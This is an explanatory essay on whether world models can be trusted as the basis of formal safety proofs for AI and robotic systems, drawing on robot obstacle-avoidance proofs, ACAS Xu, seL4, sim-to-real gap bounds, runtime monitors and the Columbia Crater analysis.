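# World models for safety proofs: can a formal model be trusted enough to verify AI systems against it?

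## What does a safety proof need from a world model?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers use it on computer chips, operating systems and railway signalling, where much of what they want to prove concerns the machine alone. Some AI researchers want to extend the method to AI systems that act in the world, by steering vehicles, running plants or advising people. A proof about such a system has to cover what happens after the system acts. It therefore needs both a description of the system and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Much of the disagreement over whether anyone can prove an AI system safe is about whether anyone can write a trustworthy world model.

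### Outputs and outcomes

A robot carries shelves through a warehouse where people also walk. Its software reads the distance sensors and sends a command to the wheels twenty times a second. An engineer could prove that the software sends the command to brake whenever a sensor reading falls below two metres. This is a property of outputs. It relates the software's commands to its sensor readings, so the program text contains everything the proof needs. The warehouse owner wants a property of outcomes, which is that the robot does not run into anyone. The same software might stop the robot in time on a dry floor but let it hit someone on an oily one, so no argument from the program alone can establish that the robot is safe.

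ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used neural networks to compress a very large table of turn advisories, and these networks became a standard test for verification methods. Most of that work checked the networks' outputs, such as whether they command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the equations of flight to check whether two aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation. They made favorable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search still found near mid-air collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned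 it back into the path. When the intruder could fly at any speed in the design range, Bak and Tran proved safety only for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, although the aircraft's design range starts at 100. They also proved safety for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs apply to a variant of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid.

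### World model, specification, verifier

The current framing comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which splits a safety guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model takes a present state and an action and gives what can happen next. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, wrote one that fits the warehouse well. Their robot drives in arcs on a flat floor, accelerates at no more than A, can brake at b, and reconsiders its course at least every ε seconds. Obstacles move continuously, at no more than speed V, and the model contains little else. Descriptions of this kind are much older than the AI debate, and *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) notes that traditional safety engineering calls them the Environment. Bloomfield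 and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, hold that any system that interacts with the world needs a predictive model of it, even if that model exists only in the equations the designer used to derive the control law.

Machine learning researchers also use "world model" for a trained network that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions and plan. Such a network can serve as the premise of a proof only if someone can state its assumptions and how wrong its predictions may be. According to *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), these networks typically leave operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints outside the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in sensing, memory, evaluation or execution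 can also lead to unsafe decisions.

A safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, and it can use only quantities that the world model contains. A requirement that a robot never startle anyone, for example, would need a model that represents people being startled. Mitsch and colleagues could not require that a robot never collide with moving obstacles, because a person may walk into a robot that has already stopped. They instead proved passive safety, which means that whenever the robot's speed is not zero, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. Passive safety still allows the robot to stop suddenly in front of someone who cannot stop in time, so they also proved a stronger property, that the robot leaves others enough room to brake. To do this, they had to add bounds to the model on how quickly obstacles react and slow down.

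The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model, in a form that others can audit. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera. In their model the robot may brake at any moment and may stay put once it has stopped, but it may accelerate or pick a new curve only if its distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

d > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)),

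where v is the robot's current speed. The opening term is the robot's braking distance. V·v/b is the ground an obstacle can cover while the robot brakes, and the remainder pays for the delay before the robot can next change its mind. With v and V at 1 metre per second, A and b at 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the terms come to 0.5, 1 and about 0.2 metres, so the robot needs 1.7 metres of clear floor. The proof then works by induction. While the robot moves, its distance to any obstacle exceeds the first two terms. A robot at rest satisfies this trivially, and the prover confirms that no permitted choice over one control cycle can break it. It therefore holds after any number of cycles.

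*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, describes verification as the question "did I build the system right?" A proof settles that question for the robot in the model, but Mitsch and colleagues state plainly that it cannot show whether the model is realistic.

### Three ways to describe the next state

A deterministic model assigns exactly one next state to each state and action. For example, the robot's position, speed and braking determine where it will be next. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to several possible next states, so the person ahead might keep walking with probability 0.95 and turn towards the robot with probability 0.05. A nondeterministic model lists the possible next states without assigning them probabilities, which is different from treating them as equally likely. Mitsch and colleagues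 model obstacles this way, allowing each obstacle to move in any direction at any speed up to V at each step. The proof must hold for every possibility listed, including a person charging straight at the robot.

The choice between a probabilistic and a nondeterministic model determines what kind of guarantee is possible, as work on ACAS Xu shows. Its designers computed the original table of advisories from a probabilistic model and judged the system by simulating 1.5 million encounters. One such study estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, given bounded errors in sensing and control. Bak and Tran used deterministic equations of motion but left the starting positions and speeds nondeterministic, so the proof would fail if any starting state in the design range led to a collision. It did fail. Yet when they ran random simulations under the same assumptions,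 with the aircraft starting at different altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million runs found only 0.07 collisions on average. Someone who saw only the simulations would think the problem negligible, but the low rate is reassuring only if real encounters resemble the sampled ones.

Many models mix these descriptions, using probabilities where good frequency data exist and bare lists elsewhere. Intermediate forms also exist, such as credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief.

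### Accurate without being exact

For a safety proof, a world model only needs to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it permits every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. A model of a warehouse, for example, doesn't have to predict what each person will do, as long as it permits everything they might do. If no behaviour the model permits leads to a collision, then no real behaviour does either, given some formal conditions on how states of the model match states of the world. The extra behaviours can make the proof harder to find without making its conclusion false.

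A world model is accurate if what it rules out does not happen, and exact if it rules out nearly everything. A safety proof needs an accurate model, but how exact the model must be depends on the specification. For example, a model that predicts the robot's battery cells will be at 31.4 °C in ten minutes is exact but almost certainly wrong. A model that predicts only that they will stay below 50 °C may well be right, and it is all the proof needs if the cells are harmless up to 60 °C. If the limit were 45 °C, the 50 °C bound would still be true but too loose to prove the cells safe.

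Mitsch and colleagues deliberately make their model err on the side of safety by underestimating what their robot can do and overestimating what obstacles can do. To keep the arithmetic manageable, they also measure distance by the larger of the two differences in coordinates, which makes the robot keep up to 41 percent more room diagonally than it needs.

A drawback of over-approximation is that a collision in the model may not correspond to any collision in the world. Bak and Tran make this point about an earlier analysis of a simpler avoidance system. That analysis could sometimes prove safety, but it was a poor source of real counterexamples because it over-approximated where the aircraft might go.

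### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank world models by how strong a justification stands behind them. The warehouse illustrations are added here.

| Level | World model | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers test the robot and watch for collisions |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A network trained on warehouse video predicts the result of each command |
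| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by humans | The generator proposes models of braking and walking, and engineers check how highly it rates textbook mechanics |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine help, that human experts have audited in full | Experts go through every equation and every bound |
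| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Someone derives the braking bound from the physics of tyre and floor |
| 5 | No particular model, because the specification quantifies over all possible worlds | The guarantee holds whatever the floor and the people do |

The word "causal" at levels 2 and 3 matters because a correlation in past data does not establish what happens when conditions change. In Zou's example, a network has learned that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but an engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model alongside a symbolic abstraction of it that formal tools can analyze. If this succeeds, learned models could rise above level 1, but for now it is mostly a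 research programme.

The model by Mitsch and colleagues is closest to level 3, although it uses only bounds where the scale specifies probabilities. Humans wrote it and can read all of it, but nobody derived b from the physics of rubber. Level 5, the top of the scale, uses no model at all, so a proof there can't fail because its model is wrong. However, very few properties of outcomes hold in every possible world, and most of those that do are close to properties of outputs. A higher level also doesn't imply better predictions. A level 1 simulator may forecast a crowd better than any equations an expert could audit.

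Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that combines levels. A self-driving car uses neural networks to build a model of the road, which is roughly level 1 on this scale. It also has an automatic emergency brake that uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and control laws derived from a model of vehicle dynamics, which is nearer to level 3. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for the brake within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But the brake is crude. The car's main system may correctly identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the brake detects an unclassified obstruction and stops the car hard, perhaps with another car close behind. A subtler guard could check each planned manoeuvre against the learned model of the road, but it would inherit every error in that model.

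### How a model fails a proof

A model can leave out something that happens. Suppose oil on the warehouse floor halves the robot's braking power. Mitsch and colleagues prove a version of their theorem that allows for weakened brakes, and with the figures used above it requires about 3.3 metres of clearance instead of 1.7. A robot that relies on the original model will keep only 1.7 metres and can hit a person walking towards it. The original proof is still valid, but its guarantee doesn't hold on that floor because its premise about braking power is false there, and rereading the proof won't reveal this.

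A model can also allow so many possibilities that nothing useful can be proved. When the nearest obstacle is 25 centimetres away, as in a narrow doorway, the robot can pass at 0.61 metres per second if obstacles never move. The simple model for moving obstacles has one speed limit, V, for all of them, so it assumes that even the door frame could move that fast. With V at 1 metre per second, the robot's permitted speed falls to 0.13 metres per second. With V at 2.5, a gentle jog, the robot may not move at all, and the proof shows only that a stationary robot won't hit anyone. Mitsch and colleagues fix this by giving each obstacle its own limit, which works here because door frames are known not to move.

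Critics doubt that such repairs exist for harder subjects. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the framework, asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A comment on the essay calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound approximations are feasible. That is too strong as a general claim, because the warehouse robot has a useful model of people based on one number, their top speed. It is much less clear what number would suffice for an AI system that talks to people. A model in which people might do anything after hearing any sentence would be sound, but it couldn't be used to prove the system safe.

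## When does a proof about a model hold for the real system?

The robot's proof was still valid on the oily warehouse floor, but it didn't protect anyone. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this kind of failure decades before the current debate over AI, and most of them came to roughly the same conclusion, that a proof holds for the real system to the extent that its premises are true of that system. The difficult part is finding out what the premises are and whether they hold.

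### The old objection

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that proving the station's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and engineers write both in terms of the same model. If that model omits the moon, the program can meet its specification and still raise a false alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He wrote that logic had a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. Running a simulation doesn't help, because a simulator is itself a model.

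The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program verification*, arguing that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which is a causal model of that structure. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists answered with an angry letter. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that verification had ever aimed to guarantee absolutely what happens on hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had written as if it had. He then distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies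 to physical systems but isn't conclusive. Given that distinction, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is nearly Smith's position.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that physicists have proved theorems about planets since Newton. The theorems concern a mathematical model of the planets, and we learn how good the model is by observation. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary. This seems right. The argument rules out unconditional guarantees about machines, which engineers never had, but not conditional ones. A conditional guarantee applies to a real system only if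 its conditions hold.

### What verified software takes for granted

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that keeps a computer's other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code does what the specification requires, and for some processors the proof extends to the binary code. The remaining premises fit on one page, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof takes about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on trust, along with about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. It assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. It also assumes that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory, so anyone who adds a device with direct memory access has to verify its driver as well.

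The developers' proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. They know this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The proof therefore covers only the channels in the model, and a program that measures how long operations take might still learn secrets.

Gerwin Klein, one of the people behind seL4, told Paulson that they still test the system, including the code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, and timing. They also test verified code to confirm that the interface is what they meant to specify.

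If the proofs are correct, any remaining failures should come from their premises. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) checked this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They studied three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate data across several servers. They read the code, tested the systems under faulty network and disk behaviour, and found 16 bugs.

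| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification does not demand that a duplicated request take effect only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

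Many of the shim bugs came from small false assumptions about the surroundings. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A single duplicated packet could show a user the reply to a message while hiding the message itself. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs. They looked specifically for errors in the protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. The study examined only three prototypes and left out bugs in the operating system and hardware, but the proofs seem to have removed the errors they covered. The faulty interface code was typically a few hundred lines long, which a team can read and test. An AI system that acts in a warehouse or a city has a much larger interface with its surroundings.

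### The condition for carrying a result over

Let S be the set of states of the real system, including the AI system and everything around it that matters. Write s → s′ if the real system can pass from state s to state s′ in one step. Let M be the set of states of the model, and write m ⇒ m′ for a step that the model permits. A simulation relation R pairs real states with model states that stand for them, and it has to satisfy these conditions:

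1. Every state in which the real system can start has a partner among the model's starting states.
2. If s has the partner m and s → s′, then the model permits some step m ⇒ m′ where m′ is a partner of s′.
3. A harmful real state has only harmful partners.

If such a relation exists and the model never reaches a harmful state, the real system never reaches one either. Every real run has a matching run of the model, because condition 1 supplies the model's first state and condition 2 supplies each later one. If the real run reached a harmful state, condition 3 would make the matching model state harmful too, which contradicts the assumption that the model never reaches one.

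A simple robot might have three states: driving, braking, and in contact with a person. On a dry floor, it can keep driving, go from driving to braking, or go from braking back to driving. A coarse model has only two states, apart and contact, and its only step leads from apart to apart. Driving and braking are both paired with apart, and the robot's contact state is paired with the model's. The robot starts out driving, so the model starts in apart. Each of the robot's three steps begins and ends in a state paired with apart, so the model can match all of them. Since the model never reaches contact, neither does the robot. The model also allows the robot to brake forever, which the real one never does, but this doesn't affect the proof that the robot avoids contact.

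If the floor is oily, the robot can also go from braking to contact. The model has no step from apart to contact, so condition 2 fails. An engineer could make the model sound again by adding that step, but the model would then allow a collision at any moment.

A computer can check condition 2 for two pieces of software because both are formal objects. Nobody has a full list of the real steps in a warehouse, and any list someone wrote down would be another model. Engineers can prove that a rough model covers a finer one, and that the finer one covers one that is finer still. But the link from the finest model to the real warehouse rests on measurement, and Smith found no theory for that link.

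### Small errors over many steps

Since measurement always leaves some doubt, suppose the model covers each step only with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happened earlier in the run. The probability that it covers all of n steps is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 37 percent. The warehouse robot sends twenty commands a second, so it completes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. To keep the figure at 99 percent over an eight-hour shift, ε would have to be about 1 in 57 million.

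The condition "whatever happened earlier" matters. If ε is only the average error rate at each step, the errors might be spread so that almost every run contains one, and we can guarantee only that a run is error-free with probability at least 1 − nε, which here is zero. Errors may also cluster. Suppose one run in a thousand takes place on an oily floor, and the model is wrong throughout that run and right in all the others. The error rate at each step is still 0.001, but 99.9 percent of runs contain no error.

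The 37 percent is a lower bound on the share of runs to which the proof applies from start to finish. It doesn't predict the collision rate, because the robot may avoid collisions in many of the other runs. But the bound holds only if ε holds in the states that the system actually visits, and a planner that searches for high scores may steer toward the states where the model is least accurate.

### Measuring the gap

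If a model is slightly wrong, an engineer can try to measure by how much and widen it accordingly. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, set out a way to do this for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They compare a simple model, with three equations for position and heading, to a detailed physics simulator called Gazebo that includes random disturbances. They want a function γ that bounds the difference between the two for every state x and command u:

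|E f̂ᵢ(x, u, w) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u).

Here i is the index of one coordinate of the state, such as the heading. The simple model predicts fᵢ as the next value of that coordinate. The simulator produces f̂ᵢ, which depends on random noise w, and E is the average over that noise.

They first choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance r of at least one of them. For each sample state and each command, they run the simulator 1,000 times for a hundredth of a second and average the results. The observed gap is the difference between this average and the simple model's prediction.

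γ has a fixed form, a weighted sum of simple functions of x and u. A solver then chooses the weights that make the maximum of γ as small as possible while keeping γ at every sample at least as large as the observed gap plus a tolerance δ₁.

The tolerance is needed because the average of 1,000 runs only estimates the true average. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the variance of the simulator's result is at most σ². Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the average of N runs is off by more than δ₁ with probability at most σ²/(δ₁²N). Quadrupling the number of runs therefore halves the tolerance needed for the same confidence.

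This leaves the states between the samples, which nobody tried. For these they assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that a quantity can change only so fast as the state changes. If L is the combined limit for the model, the simulator's averages and the weighted sum, then moving from a sample to a state nearby adds at most L·r to the gap. The finished bound is

γᵢ(x, u) = L·r + (weighted sum) + δ₂,

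where δ₂ is a second tolerance for sampling error, this time in the comparison of neighbouring states. In practice they estimate both L and σ² from data. A sudden change that no sample caught, such as a wheel striking a kerb, could break the bound.

A controller can now treat the simple model's prediction as the centre of a box of width 2γ and plan for every next state in the box. In the simulator, 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point ended in a collision under a controller from an earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, and none did under the new controller. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) had replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent more functions, but it also treated the simulator as deterministic.

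The theorem bounds only the average next state, and an average path can pass safely between two obstacles while individual runs hit one or the other. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to cover individual runs in future. The theorem's probability also applies to one state and command at a time, while a run passes through many. Zero collisions in 1,000 test runs is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 in 1,000.

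More important for safety proofs, the bound covers only the gap between a simple model and a better simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave comparison with real-world data to later work. If the simulated floor in Gazebo has no oil on it, γ does not account for oil on the real floor.

### Moving a certificate to another system

Some proofs are easy for a simplified system but very hard for the one engineers want to use. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do the proof on the simplified system and transfer the result. Its example is a quadrotor, a four-propeller drone that has to tilt before it can move sideways. The simplified system is a point that can accelerate in any direction.

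For the point, they write a control barrier function b₁. It is zero or positive in safe states, and some available command always keeps it from dropping below zero. For each state x₂ of the quadrotor they then find the best-matching state of the point, Π(x₂). A simulation function V measures how much mismatch remains. The barrier for the quadrotor is

b₂(x₂) = b₁(Π(x₂)) − φ(V(Π(x₂), x₂)),

where φ is a margin that grows with the mismatch. If b₁ measures distance to a wall, the point is 1 metre away and the margin is 0.3 metres, the quadrotor has to act as though it had 0.7 metres left.

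b₂ is provably a valid barrier for the quadrotor as long as the margin grows steeply enough. For a mismatch of size s, the condition is φ′(s)·α(s) ≥ β(φ(s)) + ρ(s), where φ′ is the slope of the margin, α is the rate at which the mismatch shrinks, β is the rate at which b₁ lets the system approach the edge of the safe set, and ρ is the error left over because the two machines never match perfectly. If the mismatch shrinks slowly, the margin must be steeper and takes up more room.

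This relaxes the simulation relation, since the two systems only need to stay within a distance that the margin covers instead of matching step for step. However, the theorem requires equations for both systems, so the quadrotor in the proof is also a set of equations. If those equations leave out a cracked propeller, V does not reflect its effect.

### Checking the premises while the system runs

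Engineers can check the model continuously while the system runs instead of trusting it in advance. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed alongside the KeYmaera prover, derives an arithmetic test from a verified model. The test checks whether the model permits the step from one sensor reading to the next. If it doesn't, the proof no longer covers the system's behavior, and the system switches to a fallback such as an emergency stop. ModelPlex also proves that the test matches the model, so the test doesn't add an unverified assumption.

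Suppose the warehouse robot brakes from 1 metre per second and its model assumes a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. After one control cycle of 0.05 seconds, its speed should be at most 0.95 metres per second. If oil has halved its braking power, the speed will be 0.975, and an accurate speed sensor will show that the assumption is false. But the sensor can't reveal the fault until the robot brakes, when it has 1.7 metres of clearance instead of the 3.3 it should have. The fallback relies on the same brakes. A monitor like this assumes that the sensors are accurate, that the violation shows up early enough, and that the fallback still works when the model has failed.

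Simplex is an older design that pairs an advanced controller that may be impossible to verify with a simple backup that engineers have verified. The advanced controller runs as long as the system stays in states from which the backup could still bring it to safety. In one variant, the switch predicts the system's state a step or two ahead and hands control to the backup before the system leaves that region. The proof then has to cover only the backup and the switch, so the advanced controller can be as opaque as a large neural network. But the boundary of the recoverable region comes from a model, and if the model overestimates the brakes, the handover comes too late. The design also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping a ground robot, which isn't always available, since an aircraft can't stop in flight and an AI system can't take back a message it has already sent.

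Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, apply the same division of labour inside a robot's neural networks. A large pretrained network interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also reads the safety sensors and chooses the action. They verify only the small network, but for every list the large one could send, so the certificate holds even if the large network hallucinates. Where they can't certify the small network, a runtime shield replaces its unsafe actions. They observed no safety violations in their simulated tests, and one policy also ran on a physical robot without retraining.

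Corsi and colleagues proved a property of the indoor robot's outputs, that it never takes certain actions when it gets certain sensor readings. The robot senses obstacles with 11 laser beams spread over the half-circle in front of it. It could hit a glass door, or a thin table leg between two beams, without violating that property.

### Can anyone guarantee physical behaviour?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of plans to prove AI systems safe, argues that proofs work on symbols, so the most anyone should expect is guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a verification tool to exclude certain internal faults in the landing software. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so the proof did not address the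 rest. Dickson also asks how a machine's owner could know that it matches the one in the proof and has no hidden defect in its circuits.

Nora Ammann, who defends such plans, replies that the model has to be sound but not exact, and that monitors, backup controllers and short time horizons can make up for much of what it misses. She argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that this one at least makes them explicit. She limits her claim to subjects that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she doesn't expect the approach to work for chatbots. In 1985, Smith similarly named warehouse inventories and flight paths near airports among the areas where modelling has its best chance.

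Dickson is right that no proof gives an unconditional guarantee about a physical system, and Ammann doesn't claim otherwise. Dickson is also right about inspection, since no theorem can show that nobody has tampered with a particular chip. But a proof can still provide more than an estimate. A technician can test every morning whether a robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If it does, and the model's other premises hold, the proof covers every encounter the model permits, including ones that no test drive would have produced. Dickson's demand for complete data about initial conditions applies mainly to models that predict exactly what will happen, and a model that only sets limits needs much less data.

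Ammann's reply is weakest on how anyone would establish that a model is sound. She mentions a table-tennis robot trained in a simulator that simplified the rubber on the bat. The simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as she says, it has no certified error bound. She suggests that a monitor could notice when reality departs from it. One commenter objected that anyone who really had a guarantee wouldn't need monitoring. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but somebody has to monitor the conditions of a conditional one, and the oily floor shows that monitoring may not be enough. For a braking distance, engineers can add clearance and test the floor. Dickson and Ammann disagree most sharply about cases where nobody yet has such a short list of things to test, such as the effects of an unfamiliar virus on the human body.

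## How do engineers decide that a simulation can be trusted?

Smith found no theory of how models relate to the world, but engineers who simulate aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices still have to decide whether to act on a model's predictions. They have developed a practice for this called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. It gives them estimates of how wrong a model may be and a record of the conditions in which someone has checked it, but not proof that the model is right.

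### Solving the equations accurately

"Verification" has a narrower meaning in engineering simulation than in formal verification. A program that simulates air flowing over a wing can't solve the equations of flow exactly, so it divides the air into a grid of small cells and computes an approximate answer. Code verification checks that the program solves its equations without programming mistakes, for instance by running it on a problem whose exact solution is known. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result. Validation compares results with measurements of the real system.

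Suppose a program computes a wing's lift coefficient on three grids, each twice as fine as the last, and gets 0.920, 0.960 and 0.970. The order of convergence, which describes how fast the error shrinks, is

p = ln[(0.960 − 0.920)/(0.970 − 0.960)] / ln 2 = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

Each refinement changes the answer by a quarter as much as the one before. If this continues, further refinements will add 0.0025, then about 0.0006, and so on, for a total of 0.0033. The extrapolated answer is therefore about 0.973. The grid convergence index turns this into an error band for the finest grid:

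1.25 × (0.010/0.970)/(2² − 1) ≈ 0.43 percent.

The factor 1.25 is a conventional safety margin, so the index is an estimate, not a proven bound. The estimate also assumes that the grids are fine enough for the pattern to have settled. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) calls this extremely difficult to achieve in complex applications. Even a perfect result would only show that 0.973 is close to the solution of the program's equations. If those equations leave out ice on the wing, the results will converge on the lift of a clean wing as the grids get finer.

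### Keeping chance and ignorance apart

Roy and Oberkampf work through the example of a wind tunnel that accelerates air to eight times the speed of sound. If the air entering the test section falls below 80 K, it can condense and damage the aircraft models inside. The goal is 95 percent confidence that the air won't condense. A single simulation gives 85.3 K, which seems to leave a safe margin of 5.3 K.

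Two of the inputs are uncertain for different reasons. The temperature of the supply air varies by chance from run to run, and measurements show that it follows a bell curve around 1,200 K with a standard deviation of 40 K. The effective radius of the test section depends on whether the layer of air along the wall is smooth or turbulent, which nobody has measured. Roy and Oberkampf know only that the radius is between 0.13 and 0.14 metres, so they represent it as an interval, without assigning probabilities to the values inside it.

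They pick ten radii from the interval and simulate 100 supply temperatures for each. Each radius yields a curve showing the probability that the air is colder than a given temperature. The outermost curves enclose a probability box, or p-box, which gives a lowest and a highest probability for each temperature. A p-box is a simple way to specify a credal set. Treating the radius as random would have averaged colder cases with warmer ones, giving a single probability for each temperature. But if the layer is smooth, every run is at the cold end, and the average understates the danger.

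The next step is to measure the model's own error. Roy and Oberkampf use the area between two curves,

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx,

where F(x) is the simulated probability of a temperature of at most x, and S(x) is the share of measurements at or below x. If the simulation were always 2 K too warm, d would be 2 K. They invented measurements for the example, at supply pressures of 7, 10 and 12 megapascals, and these give areas of 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 K.

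However, the tunnel will run at 20 megapascals, where there are no measurements. A straight line through the three areas gives 2.30 K at that pressure, to which they add a margin of

t·s·√(1 + 1/N + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 12.71 × 0.02433 × 3.125 ≈ 0.97 K.

Here, s measures the scatter of the areas around the line, N is the number of tests, x is the new pressure and x̄ is the average tested pressure. The factor t is large because there are only three tests. The engineers widen the p-box on each side by the resulting 3.27 K, and by another 0.86 K for numerical error. At 95 percent confidence, the chance that the temperature falls below 80 K is then between 0 and 25 percent, so the tunnel needs hotter supply air.

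The weakest step is the extrapolation from 12 to 20 megapascals. The margin grows with distance from the tests, but its calculation relies on the error continuing to follow a straight line. That may not hold here, because the air layer is smooth at all three test pressures and may be turbulent at 20, and no test has checked the model in turbulent conditions. Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that a prediction beyond the tested conditions is no longer an assessment of accuracy. Their method also doesn't cover cases where the tests measured a different quantity or a distantly related system. In 2012 the National Research Council noted that many questions about the field's mathematical foundations were still open.

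### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, about 81 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs how engineers assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Boeing analysts estimated from film that the foam was up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches and had struck at about 750 feet per second. To predict how deeply it had penetrated the heat-resistant tiles, they used an equation called Crater:

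p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth of the damage; L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the foam; and V is the speed at which it drives into the tile. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. For a given shape and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to d. Engineers had checked the equation only with small projectiles fired at single tiles, because they didn't believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

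| | Validated range | Foam in the Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter d | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Ratio L/d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was about 400 times larger than the largest test piece, though the analysts believed at the time that it might be 640 times larger. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

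Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. The first was physically reasonable, since Crater ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second was that they regarded Crater as conservative, because it had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made in tests. But those tests showed only that it overestimated damage from small pieces. According to the Board, its precision was unknown outside the validated limits.

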